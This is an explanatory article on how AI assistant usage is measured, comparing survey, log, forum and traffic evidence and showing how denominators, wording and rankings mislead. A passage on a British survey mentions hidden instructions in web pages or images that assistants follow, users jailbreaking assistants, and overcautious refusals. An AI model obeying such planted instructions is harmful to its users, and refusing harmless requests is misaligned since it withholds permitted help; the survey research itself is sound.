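# How we know what people actually use AI assistants for

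## What a claim about AI use measures

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. People use them for computer code, recipes, medical questions, company and much else. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of them use such chatbots and 24% do so every day.

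Economists want to know what people use AI assistants for because it bears on jobs. Companies and lawmakers want to know because it helps them decide which harms to guard against. The answers usually reach the public as percentages, such as the share of AI use that is for work or for emotional support. These percentages are hard to obtain, and it is often unclear what they are percentages of.

Privacy is part of the difficulty. The company that runs an assistant keeps the record of its conversations, so outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to publish or find another way to get data. Even the company's own staff may not be free to read the conversations. *Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a tool that gives the company's analysts only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

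This is even harder because people use AI assistants for so many things. Opening ChatGPT reveals almost nothing about what someone wants, whereas a person who opens a weather app wants the weather. When Anthropic ran its tool on 1 million Claude conversations, "web and mobile application development" made up over 10% of them, and there were thousands of much smaller groups, including dream interpretation and crossword hints.

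### Five measures

If someone states that a certain percentage of AI use is for emotional support, the number could be any of the following.

- User prevalence is the share of people who have used an assistant for a given purpose at least once in a stated period.
- Conversation share is the share of all conversations that are about that purpose.
- Message share is the share of all messages sent by users that are about it.
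- Token share is the share of all tokens that go to it. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes.
- Time share is the share of all the time people spend with assistants that goes to it.

User prevalence counts each person once, no matter how often they use an assistant. The other measures count volume, so someone who uses an assistant all day counts far more than someone who uses it once a week.

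The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant has 1,000 users who each have 20 conversations a week, for a total of 20,000. In a given week, 100 of the users have one conversation each for emotional support. Each of those conversations has 20 user messages, and every other conversation has 5. Over the past year, 300 of the 1,000 users have had at least one conversation for emotional support.

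| Measure | Emotional support | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prevalence, one week | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10% |
| Conversation share | 100 conversations | 20,000 conversations | 0.5% |
| Message share | 2,000 messages | 101,500 messages | about 2% |
| User prevalence, one year | 300 users | 1,000 users | 30% |

All four figures are correct. A newspaper could accurately report that nearly a third of users go to the assistant for emotional support, and the company could accurately reply that this is one conversation in 200. The message share is about four times the conversation share because the emotional conversations are four times as long.

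The share of conversations about some purpose differs from the share of people who have had at least one such conversation. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives the simplest way to estimate one from the other. If each conversation independently has probability q of being about that purpose, the probability that a person has at least one such conversation in m conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The paper's example is a survey in which 57.5% of AI users had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. This does not mean that 57.5% of shopping conversations end in a purchase, because a person with many such conversations needs only one purchase to answer yes.

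In the invented example, q is 0.005. With m at 20, a week of conversations, the formula gives 9.5%, close to the 10% in the table. With m at 1,040, a year of conversations, it gives 99.5%, but the table has 30%. The formula's result for the year is too high because the same people keep having emotional conversations. The 100 emotional conversations a week add up to 5,200 a year, spread across 300 people, or about 17 each. Estimating user prevalence from a conversation share therefore requires knowing how concentrated the use is, and published conversation shares rarely come with that information.

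Real records show gaps of the same kind. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and had a language model label each turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it, by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. By mid-2025 nearly 70% of participants had at least one companion turn in a month. Yet companion turns made up only 9.1% of the average participant's turns. ("Companion" is a broad label here, and much of it is role-play.)

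The 9.1% is an average of each person's own percentage, so a light user counts as much as a heavy one. Pooling every turn in the dataset gives 14.2%. The pooled figure is higher even though it includes earlier months when companion use was rarer, so heavy users probably account for much of it.

Measuring use by share of tokens gives more weight to conversations that use more of them. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared work conversations by what they produced. Those about building apps used more than three times the tokens of the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth. By token share, one conversation about building an app therefore counts as much as at least fifteen that produce explanations. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) measured usage this way across more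 than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. Their count covers what goes into a model and what comes out, including the reasoning that some models generate before they answer. Token counts are a good guide to computing work and cost, but a poor guide to how many people want a given kind of help.

Message counts can also understate use when people work with agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, its coding agent, has one human prompt. If bloggers switch from chat to Claude Code, blogging's share of messages falls steeply even if they publish as much as before.

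Time share is probably the closest measure to what people mean by "how much" they use something for a purpose, and it is the hardest to get. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected lasted 16.6 hours on average, presumably because people return to old conversations days or weeks later and the time in between is counted. Software on a person's device can measure time more accurately, but it may still count time when a page is open and the person is away.

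### Denominators and reference periods

The denominator of a percentage is the total it is a share of, which may be all adults, all users, all conversations or all messages. Gottfried and colleagues report the answers to one survey question with two denominators. They found that 20% of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

It is easy to report a percentage with the wrong denominator. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), a news story about the Pew survey, said that 42% "of adults who used chatbots" used them to search for information. The 42% is a share of all adults. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, the share among users must be about 86%.

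A single chart can also use two denominators. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) lists searching for information at 42%, tasks at work at 38%, entertainment at 25% and making or editing images and videos at 24%. The work figure is labeled as covering only employed adults, while the others cover all adults. In the survey, 59% of adults had a job, so the work figure is equivalent to about 22% of all adults (38% of 59%), which would rank fourth.

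Reports on AI use can also mix units. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies messages by topic but reports that the top three topics together make up nearly 80% of "all conversations". OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, switches between conversations, messages and "usage". OpenAI is more precise about its figures on ChatGPT's growth, stating that they count users over 18 who were active in the seven days before the first of each month.

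That seven-day window is a reference period, the stretch of time a figure covers. *What is Prevalence?*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguishes three epidemiological measures: point prevalence (at one moment), period prevalence (at any time in, say, the past 12 months) and lifetime prevalence (ever). Questions about AI use often leave unclear which of these they measure. In 2024 Pew asked a lifetime question, whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one, which seems to be about present habits but specifies no period. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the first question and could fairly answer no to the second.

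Measures of volume also depend on the period sampled. Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the same series each used a seven-day sample, so the choice of week could determine the result for seasonal topics like tax.

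### Categories, and who is in the data

Counting uses requires a taxonomy, a list of categories into which uses are sorted. The wording of the categories can affect the result more than the reference period does. Guskin and Schreier also report a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 29% of Americans used AI for health at least monthly. Pew found that 20% of adults had *ever* used chatbots for medical advice. A monthly figure cannot exceed an "ever" figure for the same behaviour in the same population at the same time. But KFF's category was "information and advice on health", from AI tools as well as chatbots, while Pew had a separate item for diet and fitness. KFF also polled about three months later, in a year when AI use was growing fast. We don't know how much of the gap each difference explains.

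Millions of conversations are too many to sort by hand, so a classifier assigns each message or conversation to a category. The classifier is now usually a language model with written instructions. The one behind the OpenRouter figures reads no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Their "roleplay" category combines role-playing games, adult content and some creative dialogue. They leave the "others" category out of most analyses, which shrinks the total and so raises every other category's share.

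Classifiers also make mistakes. Karnam and colleagues checked theirs against human judgement on 50 conversations, and it chose the right topic in 70% of them. The human annotators did not always agree with each other, so some of the error comes from the categories.

Even a small error rate can badly distort the measured share of a rare use. The invented assistant had 100 emotional conversations among 20,000. If a classifier finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,900, it is right 99% of the time but adds 199 false cases. The reported share is then 1.5%, three times the true share of 0.5%.

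Clustering instead groups conversations by similarity, without fixing the categories in advance. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to list, but a person or model must still name the groups and set how broad they are.

Selection bias arises when the people or conversations observed differ from those the claim is about. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal ChatGPT accounts and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI notes that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their 70% describes committed users and excludes people who use ChatGPT only a few times a year. A larger sample drawn from the same group would not correct this bias.

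### Five kinds of evidence

The measures a researcher can report depend largely on the source of the evidence. A survey can estimate user prevalence among all adults, but it can hardly estimate message shares, because few people could say how many messages they sent last month, let alone what each was about. A provider can compute conversation, message and token shares to several decimal places, but only for its own customers.

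Surveys, such as Pew's, record what people say when asked. Forum posts, press stories and shared transcripts record what people volunteer in public, and a well-known ranking that puts therapy first among the uses of AI is based on such posts. Log analysis studies the conversation records a provider keeps, which show what users actually typed. Data donation, in which people give their own records to researchers, as the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* did, covers what they typed and then agreed to share. App and web traffic data record which apps and sites people open and when. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) used metering software to follow visits to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini, but had to leave out the AI answers inside Google's search results because their use isn't recorded as a separate visit.

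## Surveys of people and firms

A survey can show what share of a population uses AI assistants only if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. That resemblance depends on how the pollster finds respondents.

### How pollsters find respondents

A probability panel is a group of people whom a polling organisation has picked at random and surveys repeatedly. Pew recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of households on the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It invites the adult with the next birthday in each household, so the most eager member can't just volunteer. For the February 2026 survey on AI, Gottfried and colleagues approached 5,854 panel members. Of these, 5,119 answered, 189 by telephone and the rest online.

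Pew's AI survey had a response rate of 87% among the panel members invited to take it, but most people had dropped out much earlier. Only 12% responded to the recruitment surveys. Of those whom Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when the AI survey began. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

Pew compensates by weighting. If too few young men answer, each one who does counts for more. It weights by age, education, race, party, how often people go online and whether they volunteer. Weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody has measured. If people who enjoy new technology are more likely to stay on a panel than others of the same age, education and internet habits, Pew's figures for AI use will be somewhat too high.

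The published margin of error doesn't account for this problem, because it covers only chance differences in who is sampled. For Pew's full sample, it is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. The AP-NORC Center (2025), run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 1,437 adults in July 2025 with a margin of 3.6 points. A simple random sample of about 740 people would have been as precise. Panels lose precision in this way partly because their respondents are weighted unevenly.

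Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, usually for small payments. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes one such survey, in which the company PureSpectrum questioned 5,154 American adults online in July 2026, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then reweighted the answers for these and other traits, including education and internet use. A sample like this has the right proportion of people over 65, but all of them take surveys online. That is a serious weakness in a survey about AI, because people who rarely go online are probably the least likely to use it. Opt-in panels are better suited to comparing groups within the sample, or to experiments, than to estimating how common something is.

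Some surveys have no quotas. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, recruited through Reddit forums and professional networks in late 2025, and 79.5% of their respondents used AI chat tools daily or almost daily. In Pew's survey, only about half of chatbot users used them daily. The length of the questionnaire also skewed the sample, because less frequent users were more likely to stop partway. Among people who finished every section, 81.4% were daily users, against 28.7% of those who stopped partway.

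A business survey starts from a list of firms, and someone at each firm answers on behalf of the whole firm. The main American business survey for AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, firms get an invitation by email or letter with a new login for each reporting period. The headline result is a share of businesses, so a firm with three staff counts as much as one with 30,000.

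### What Americans use, and for what

Pew's figure of 49% comes from the question "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, Gemini by 24%, Copilot by 17%, Meta AI by 14%, Grok by 8%, Claude by 6% and Character.ai, an app for conversations with invented characters, by 3%. The 49% counts light users too, and 31% of the people who said yes use a chatbot less often than several times a week.

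Pew then asked users whether they used chatbots for each of nine purposes. Apart from searching for information, the most common purposes among all users were fun (51%), making or editing images or videos (48%), medical advice (42%) and diet and fitness information (40%). Fewer used chatbots for news (27%) or companionship (8%). Among users with a job, 63% use chatbots for tasks at work.

Searching for information is the most common use in every survey that lists it as an option, but the reported share varies widely. The AP-NORC poll found that 60% of adults, and 74% of those under 30, use AI for this at least some of the time, according to the news outlet Cheddar. In the same week, YouGov polled 1,500 adults from its opt-in panel and found 15%.

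| Pollster | Date | Behaviour | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July 2025 | Using AI to search for information | 60% |
| YouGov | July 2025 | Using AI platforms such as ChatGPT or Gemini to look for information | 15% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Ever using chatbots to search for information | 42% |

The difference between "AI" and "AI platforms such as ChatGPT or Gemini" probably explains much of this. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and Pew found that 60% of adults read them, which is more than use chatbots. Someone who reads these summaries can truthfully say they use AI to search for information, even if they have never opened ChatGPT. YouGov also presented its figure in a comparison with traditional search engines, so people who mostly use those may have said no to AI.

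The type of panel can't explain the gap by itself. If members of opt-in panels are unusually fond of the internet, YouGov's figure should have been the higher one, as it was in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI, days before Pew measured chatbot use at 49%. The wording differed there too, since "have used AI" includes people who tried it once or used products that aren't chatbots.

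Pew's own trend has a smaller wording problem. In August 2024, Pew put its question only to people who had heard of AI chatbots and counted the 28% who had heard nothing about them as non-users. On that basis, 33% of all adults had used one. In 2026 Pew asked everyone, and the figure was 49%. Dropping the filter could have raised the result, but probably not by much, because few people use a chatbot without having heard of one. Pew also changed the wording from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which would tend to lower the result. Most of the rise is therefore likely to be real.

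### Use at work

Gallup has the longest run of comparable figures on AI use at work, from quarterly web surveys of more than 20,000 employees. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives the latest figures. The earlier ones are in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, in a news report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, and in *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) from WICPA, an accountants' association.

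| Quarter | At least a few times a year | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third, 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| First, 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Third, 2026 | 53% | | 16% |

The choice of column matters more than the choice of quarter. The early 2026 survey could produce a headline that half of employees use AI or one that an eighth do. The 28% figure has also appeared with a different meaning. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, gives it as the share of employees who use AI "at least weekly", which is a lower threshold than a few times a week. That figure comes from a separate study that Gallup carried out with two other organisations.

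Other pollsters seem to measure the same thing but get different results. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked a probability panel of 1,090 adults in November 2025, "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" 23% answered daily, 14% weekly, 18% occasionally and 45% never. NORC doesn't say whether these are percentages of all adults or only of those with a workplace. The second is more likely, because 37% of people over 60 reported at least occasional use and many people that age are retired.

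| Pollster | Period | What counts as use | Any use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | November 2025 | AI at the workplace | 55% | 23% |
| Gallup | Fourth quarter, 2025 | AI at work, at least a few times a year | 46% | 12% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% of employed adults | |

Estimates of how many workers used AI that winter run from 38% to 55%. Pew's is probably the lowest because it covers only chatbots, which leaves out AI inside other software. NORC's daily figure is almost double Gallup's, which is harder to explain. NORC had perhaps 600 or 700 respondents with jobs, so chance could explain only a few points of the 11-point gap. The answer options may explain more. Gallup reports people who use AI a few times a week separately, whereas someone who uses it three or four days a week has to choose between "weekly" and "daily" on NORC's scale. But the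 options can't explain the whole gap, because NORC's daily and weekly users add up to 37%, while only about a quarter of the employees Gallup surveyed used AI a few times a week or more.

### How one phrase changed the business figure

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Since November 17, 2025, it has asked about use "in any business function" rather than "in producing goods or services". Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026.

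Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the measured rate nearly doubled to 18% with the new wording, which implies an old rate of 9% or 10%. Ramp sells financial software to companies and publishes a competing index of AI adoption, so it has an interest in finding fault with the official figure, but its explanation is convincing. Managers at a software company, which doesn't make goods in the ordinary sense, may not have known how to answer the old question. A manufacturer that used AI only in finance or customer service could fairly have answered no.

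The new wording may not explain the whole jump. The new question arrived in the first release after a government shutdown, and some firms will have started using AI in the meantime. To separate the two effects, the bureau would have had to ask a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one during the same two weeks. Without that comparison, a chart that spans November 2025 will show a sharp rise in adoption that is partly due to the change in wording.

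On the day it changed the wording, the bureau also began collecting data for its second AI supplement. The supplement asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing, human resources and information technology, and about why some firms don't use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the supplement to study firms, functions and workers' tasks together. Asking about specific functions also helps respondents recall where they use AI. A manager who would say no to "does your business use AI" may remember the chatbot on the company's website when a question mentions customer service.

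### Why the employee and business figures are compatible

Fortune reported that the share of businesses using AI had reached a quarter by December 2026. In Gallup's latest figures, 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, including 16% who use it daily.

Firm size explains part of the gap between 25% and 53%. Most businesses are small, but most employees work for larger ones, which use AI more. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. But size can't explain the whole gap, because half of employees were using AI at work by then, which is more than the 37% of firms in the largest size group. Unless the very largest employers are far above the average for that group, many employees who use AI must work for firms that told the Census Bureau they don't use it.

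A hypothetical economy shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 firms employ 2,000 people. Ninety of the firms have 5 employees each and ten have 155 each. If 21 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones say they use AI, the business figure is 25%. Those 25 firms employ 725 people, or 36% of the workforce. If 80% of those employees use AI at least a few times a year, that makes 580 users. For 53% of all workers to use AI, there must be 1,060 users. The other 480 must work at the firms that said no, where they would be nearly four in ten of the 1,275 employees.

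The two-week window explains how this can happen at small firms. Suppose an employee uses AI five times a year, at random moments. A year has 26 two-week periods, so the chance of at least one use in a given period is 1 − (25/26)^5, or about 18%. If this employee is the only AI user at a five-person firm, the firm will usually answer no, and that answer will be correct.

The survey's two-week window explains very little at a firm with 155 employees, because someone there has almost certainly used AI in that time. More likely, the person who fills in the form doesn't know that colleagues use AI, or doesn't think that an employee who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email makes the firm a user of AI. If so, the business survey measures something closer to AI use that management knows about. That figure is more useful for some purposes, but it isn't the share of workplaces where people use AI.

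### Sources of error

Memory is a problem for any question about frequency. Few people will forget that they use ChatGPT every day, but someone who used it twice last spring may not remember doing so when Gallup offers "a few times a year" as an answer. People can remember a short window like the Census Bureau's more accurately, but it misses occasional use.

Surveys rarely show how consistently people answer, but one British survey gives some idea. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) first asked a large group how often they used assistants such as ChatGPT, then invited only those who reported using one at least weekly to a longer survey. Of the 1,043 people who completed it, 43 (4%) said they didn't use such assistants at all. Some may have misremembered or misread a question. Others may have claimed to be users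 to qualify for the longer survey, which paid 75 pence, compared with 15 for the screening.

Survey answers also depend on whether people recognise AI when they use it. Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and only 3% search engines. When Pew described AI summaries in search results, 60% said they read them and another 10% weren't sure. Respondents asked generally about "using AI" must decide for themselves whether such features count, so reported use can rise as people learn which features are AI, even if their behaviour stays the same. Naming products, as Pew does in its chatbot question, reduces this error but narrows the question.

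When a survey asks about a fixed list of uses, only those uses can appear in its results. AP-NORC's list had eight purposes and Pew's had nine, with only about five in common. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they had used AI to come up with ideas, roughly as many as had used it for work tasks. Pew's list had no such item, so brainstorming couldn't appear in its ranking. Pew asked about medical advice and news, which AP-NORC left out. Neither list had a separate item for schoolwork or computer code. The items also overlap, since a person who asks a chatbot about a rash could say yes to both medical advice and searching for information.

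An "other" box helps a little when a survey's list leaves out assistants that people use. Awan and colleagues at first offered five assistants to choose from, but added DeepSeek and Mistral after about 80 responses because many people were typing in one or the other. In the sample they used to compare assistants, 24.5% of people had used DeepSeek, almost the same share as had used Claude.

Errors caused by embarrassment are the hardest to measure. Students may not want to admit using AI for essays, and employees may have broken a company rule. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, only 3% told Pew that fear of others' judgement was a major reason, and 11% called it a minor one. But people who worry about what others think may also be reluctant to say so, and the figures cover chatbots in general, so they are weak evidence about particular uses such as companionship. Most people answer Pew's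 questions on a screen, without an interviewer, which should make it easier to be honest.

Researchers can test for under-reporting with a list experiment. They divide a sample at random and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one, such as "I have used AI for work I was told to do without it". People report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody reveals which. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.05, the difference of 0.15 means that about 15% of people have done the sensitive thing. If only 10% admit it when researchers ask them directly, a third of those who have done it are hiding it. (These numbers are invented.)

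The method needs very large samples. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 people in each half, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or nearly 9 percentage points. An estimate of 15% would then be consistent with the 10% who admit it, and so with no under-reporting. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 19,000 people in each half, or more than seven times Pew's entire sample.

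A cheaper approach is to ask people how many of their colleagues or classmates use AI, then compare the answers with the share who say they use it themselves. If that share is much lower, some people may be hiding their own use. They may also be overestimating how many others use AI, especially when it is in the news every day.

### Risky use in Britain

Some behaviour is easier to find with a survey than in a company's records, even if it is awkward to ask about. Grosse and Ebert studied how often ordinary users do things that create security or privacy risks. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 British adults through Prolific, an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used an assistant at least weekly. They analysed 906 responses after removing people who failed an attention check, answered too fast or turned out not to be users.

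Up to a third of these regular users did things that could help an attacker, such as giving the assistant material from an untrusted source or giving it access to other programs. A web page or image can contain hidden instructions that the assistant then follows. About half said they removed sensitive details before typing, though a few had shared information as sensitive as passwords. Most didn't know that companies can use their conversations to train models, or that they could opt out.

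A quarter had tried jailbreaking, which means getting an assistant to produce something it is built to refuse. Many people who do this wouldn't know the word, so Grosse and Ebert asked whether an assistant had ever refused a task, how the person had noticed, whether they had then tried to get the answer anyway, and why. In a first test, volunteers thought aloud while answering. They found these questions unclear and suggested a motive the researchers had missed, which was testing the assistant's boundaries. The reasons in the final results included curiosity, fun and looking for information.

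A quarter of 35.7% is about 9% of the people screened. That is a reasonable first estimate of jailbreaking among British adults in mid-2024, but with errors in both directions. Members of an online panel are likely to use AI more than the public does, while some people will not have admitted to jailbreaking. The definition is also broad enough to include rewording a harmless request after an overcautious refusal.

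A company's records would have missed much of this. They contain the document a user pasted in, but often not whether the user wrote it or a stranger sent it. A second attempt after a refusal might be a jailbreak or a clarification, depending on what the person wanted. If a user removes a client's name before sending a prompt, the records contain neither the name nor the decision to remove it. Grosse and Ebert also asked whether the user's employer allows AI, which the records can't show.

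### What only surveys can measure

People who don't use AI assistants leave no usage records, so the only way to learn why they don't is to ask them. Pew gave its 2,502 non-users five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45% and not knowing how to use chatbots for 29%. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Surveys can also measure gaps in use between age and income groups, which studies of existing users can't. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. The figures are 41% for lower-income adults and 66% for upper-income adults.

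Each company sees only what people do with its own products, so OpenAI cannot tell someone who has moved from ChatGPT to Claude for programming from someone who has stopped programming. Pew's survey suggests that chatbot users use about 2.4 brands each on average, since the shares of adults using each of seven brands add up to 116%, and 49% of adults use chatbots. The true average may be slightly lower, because Pew also asked about brands among people who had said they use no chatbot, and some of them may have named one. Among the enthusiasts Awan and colleagues surveyed, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the previous six months, and the average was 2.8.

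A survey's design can easily prevent it from showing which assistants people use together. To save time, Pew asked half its sample about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Nobody answered questions about both Claude and Gemini, so the data can't show how many people use the two.

Surveys can also ask why people choose an assistant. Awan and colleagues found that people were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, to Claude by the quality of its answers, to DeepSeek by word of mouth and to Grok by its content policy. Small groups of technically minded people gave these reasons, and habit may influence their choices more than they realise.

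The effects of using AI assistants mostly occur outside the conversation. In Pew's survey, 61% of users said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. For relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help, 15% said they hurt and 72% said they do neither. Kemp reports that frequent users at work say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. People are not always good judges of such effects. Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

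## Forum posts, press stories and shared transcripts

People often volunteer accounts of how they use AI assistants on forums such as Reddit, and some publish whole conversations. Anyone can read this material, and it includes uses that pollsters wouldn't think to list. The widely repeated claim that therapy is the top use of AI also comes from this material.

### The *Harvard Business Review* rankings

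Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consultancy called Filtered, ranked the uses of generative AI in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review* in 2024 and again a year later. Prevención Integral's reprint of *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025) includes his account of the procedure. He looked at Reddit, the question-and-answer site Quora and articles about specific uses, all from the previous 12 months. He read the posts himself and added each relevant one to the tally for its category. After several days he had a count and some quotations for each of 100 uses.

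He also rated the uses by perceived usefulness and scale of impact, "assessed qualitatively by expert review". New Savanna's *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the first entry of the full report. Therapy and companionship scored 9 out of 10 for reach, the report's term for extent of adoption, and 7 for usefulness. The magazine article doesn't explain how he combined the tally and the ratings to rank the uses.

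IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025) gives the top six for both years.

| Rank | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate ideas | Therapy and companionship |
| 2 | Therapy and companionship | Organize life |
| 3 | Specific search | Find purpose |
| 4 | Edit text | Enhance learning |
| 5 | Explore interests | Generate code |
| 6 | Fun and nonsense | Generate ideas |

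Therapy and companionship rose by only one place, but healthier living went from 75th to 10th, and 38 of the 100 uses were new to the list. People's habits probably didn't change that much in a year. *What People Use AI For Most In 2025*, a summary by the local radio station WYTM, puts the number of posts in the thousands. A typical category would then have a few dozen posts, so chance or a slightly different way of sorting them could move a use many places.

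Zao-Sanders said he wanted to publicize uses of AI so that other people would copy the good ones. A list can do that even if its order is wrong. But he also gave the list a title about how people are "really" using AI and scored each use for adoption, so readers understandably took the order as a measure of how common the uses are.

### Why a rank is not a frequency

The number of posts about a use depends on how many people use an assistant that way and how likely each of them is to write about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people use an assistant to tidy up emails and one in 100,000 of them posts about it, while 500,000 people use it to cope with grief and one in 1,000 of them posts about it. The tally would show 100 posts about email and 500 about grief, although 20 times as many people use the assistant for email. The order of posts reliably matches the order of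 users only if people are about equally likely to post about every use.

A topic's share of forum posts can differ from its share of use. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They treat a post as a sign of what its writer thought "worth posting about", which tends to be whatever is new or stirs strong feelings. Programming's share of posts fell over the three years. Dai and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT for code had become too ordinary to mention, or that programmers had moved to specialist forums. Either would lower programming's share of posts even if people used ChatGPT for code as much as before.

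The people who post are also a tiny and unusual group. About 89,000 users wrote the posts in that study, while Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million, or roughly 9,000 for every poster. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. The blogger Doug Belshaw raised this objection to the ranking after OpenAI published its study of ChatGPT use, noting in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that by June 2025 slightly more than half of ChatGPT's active users had typically feminine first names. That is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the ranking puts therapy too high or too low, since young men could be more or less likely than other people to use ChatGPT for it.

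Belshaw also complained that the report had no methodology. He quoted its introduction, which calls the procedure "rigorous" and "expert-driven" but hardly describes it. The magazine article has more detail, but not enough for anyone to repeat the work. It mentions "hundreds of subreddits" (Reddit's individual forums) without listing them, and it explains only a few of the categories. Zao-Sanders also read the posts alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have sorted them differently.

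People who post about a use may not use an assistant that way themselves. Of the four user quotations that New Savanna reproduces from the therapy entry, only one describes the writer's own use of an assistant. One writer suggests that somebody could build an app for lonely people, and another predicts that lonely people will have an AI imitate someone who rejected them. A third had found a thread where others discussed using AI to analyse their moods. The fourth talks to an assistant every day about a brain injury and family shame, but also about what to eat and how to manage the day, so that post could have gone under "organizing my life".

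The choice of categories may matter most. Zao-Sanders accepts that therapy and companionship are distinct, but he merged them because both meet a need for emotional connection. In his later article he reported that the merged category made up only about 4% of his data, while the top 20 uses together made up more than half. If he had split the category evenly, therapy and companionship would each have had about 2%. The other 19 uses in the top 20 must add up to at least 46%, and none can be much above 4%, so at least four must be above 2%. If his ranking followed the tally, neither therapy nor companionship would then have made the top four.

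Merging other categories would have had a similar effect. At least 20 of the 100 uses are about writing, and if those 20 averaged 0.2% of the data each, a single writing category would have matched therapy and companionship. Zao-Sanders also puts coding at 8%. If that is a share of posts, as his comparison with other studies implies, coding was twice as common in his data as therapy and companionship. It ranked lower because generating code and improving code were separate entries.

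Zao-Sanders argues that his 4% is not far from OpenAI's finding that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. The similarity could be a coincidence, because his figure is a share of posts and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

### How "the top use is therapy" spread

Coverage of the report omitted most of these details. In April 2025, WYTM said the report ranked the ways "everyone" uses AI. Global Dating Insights credited the finding to Harvard in its headline.

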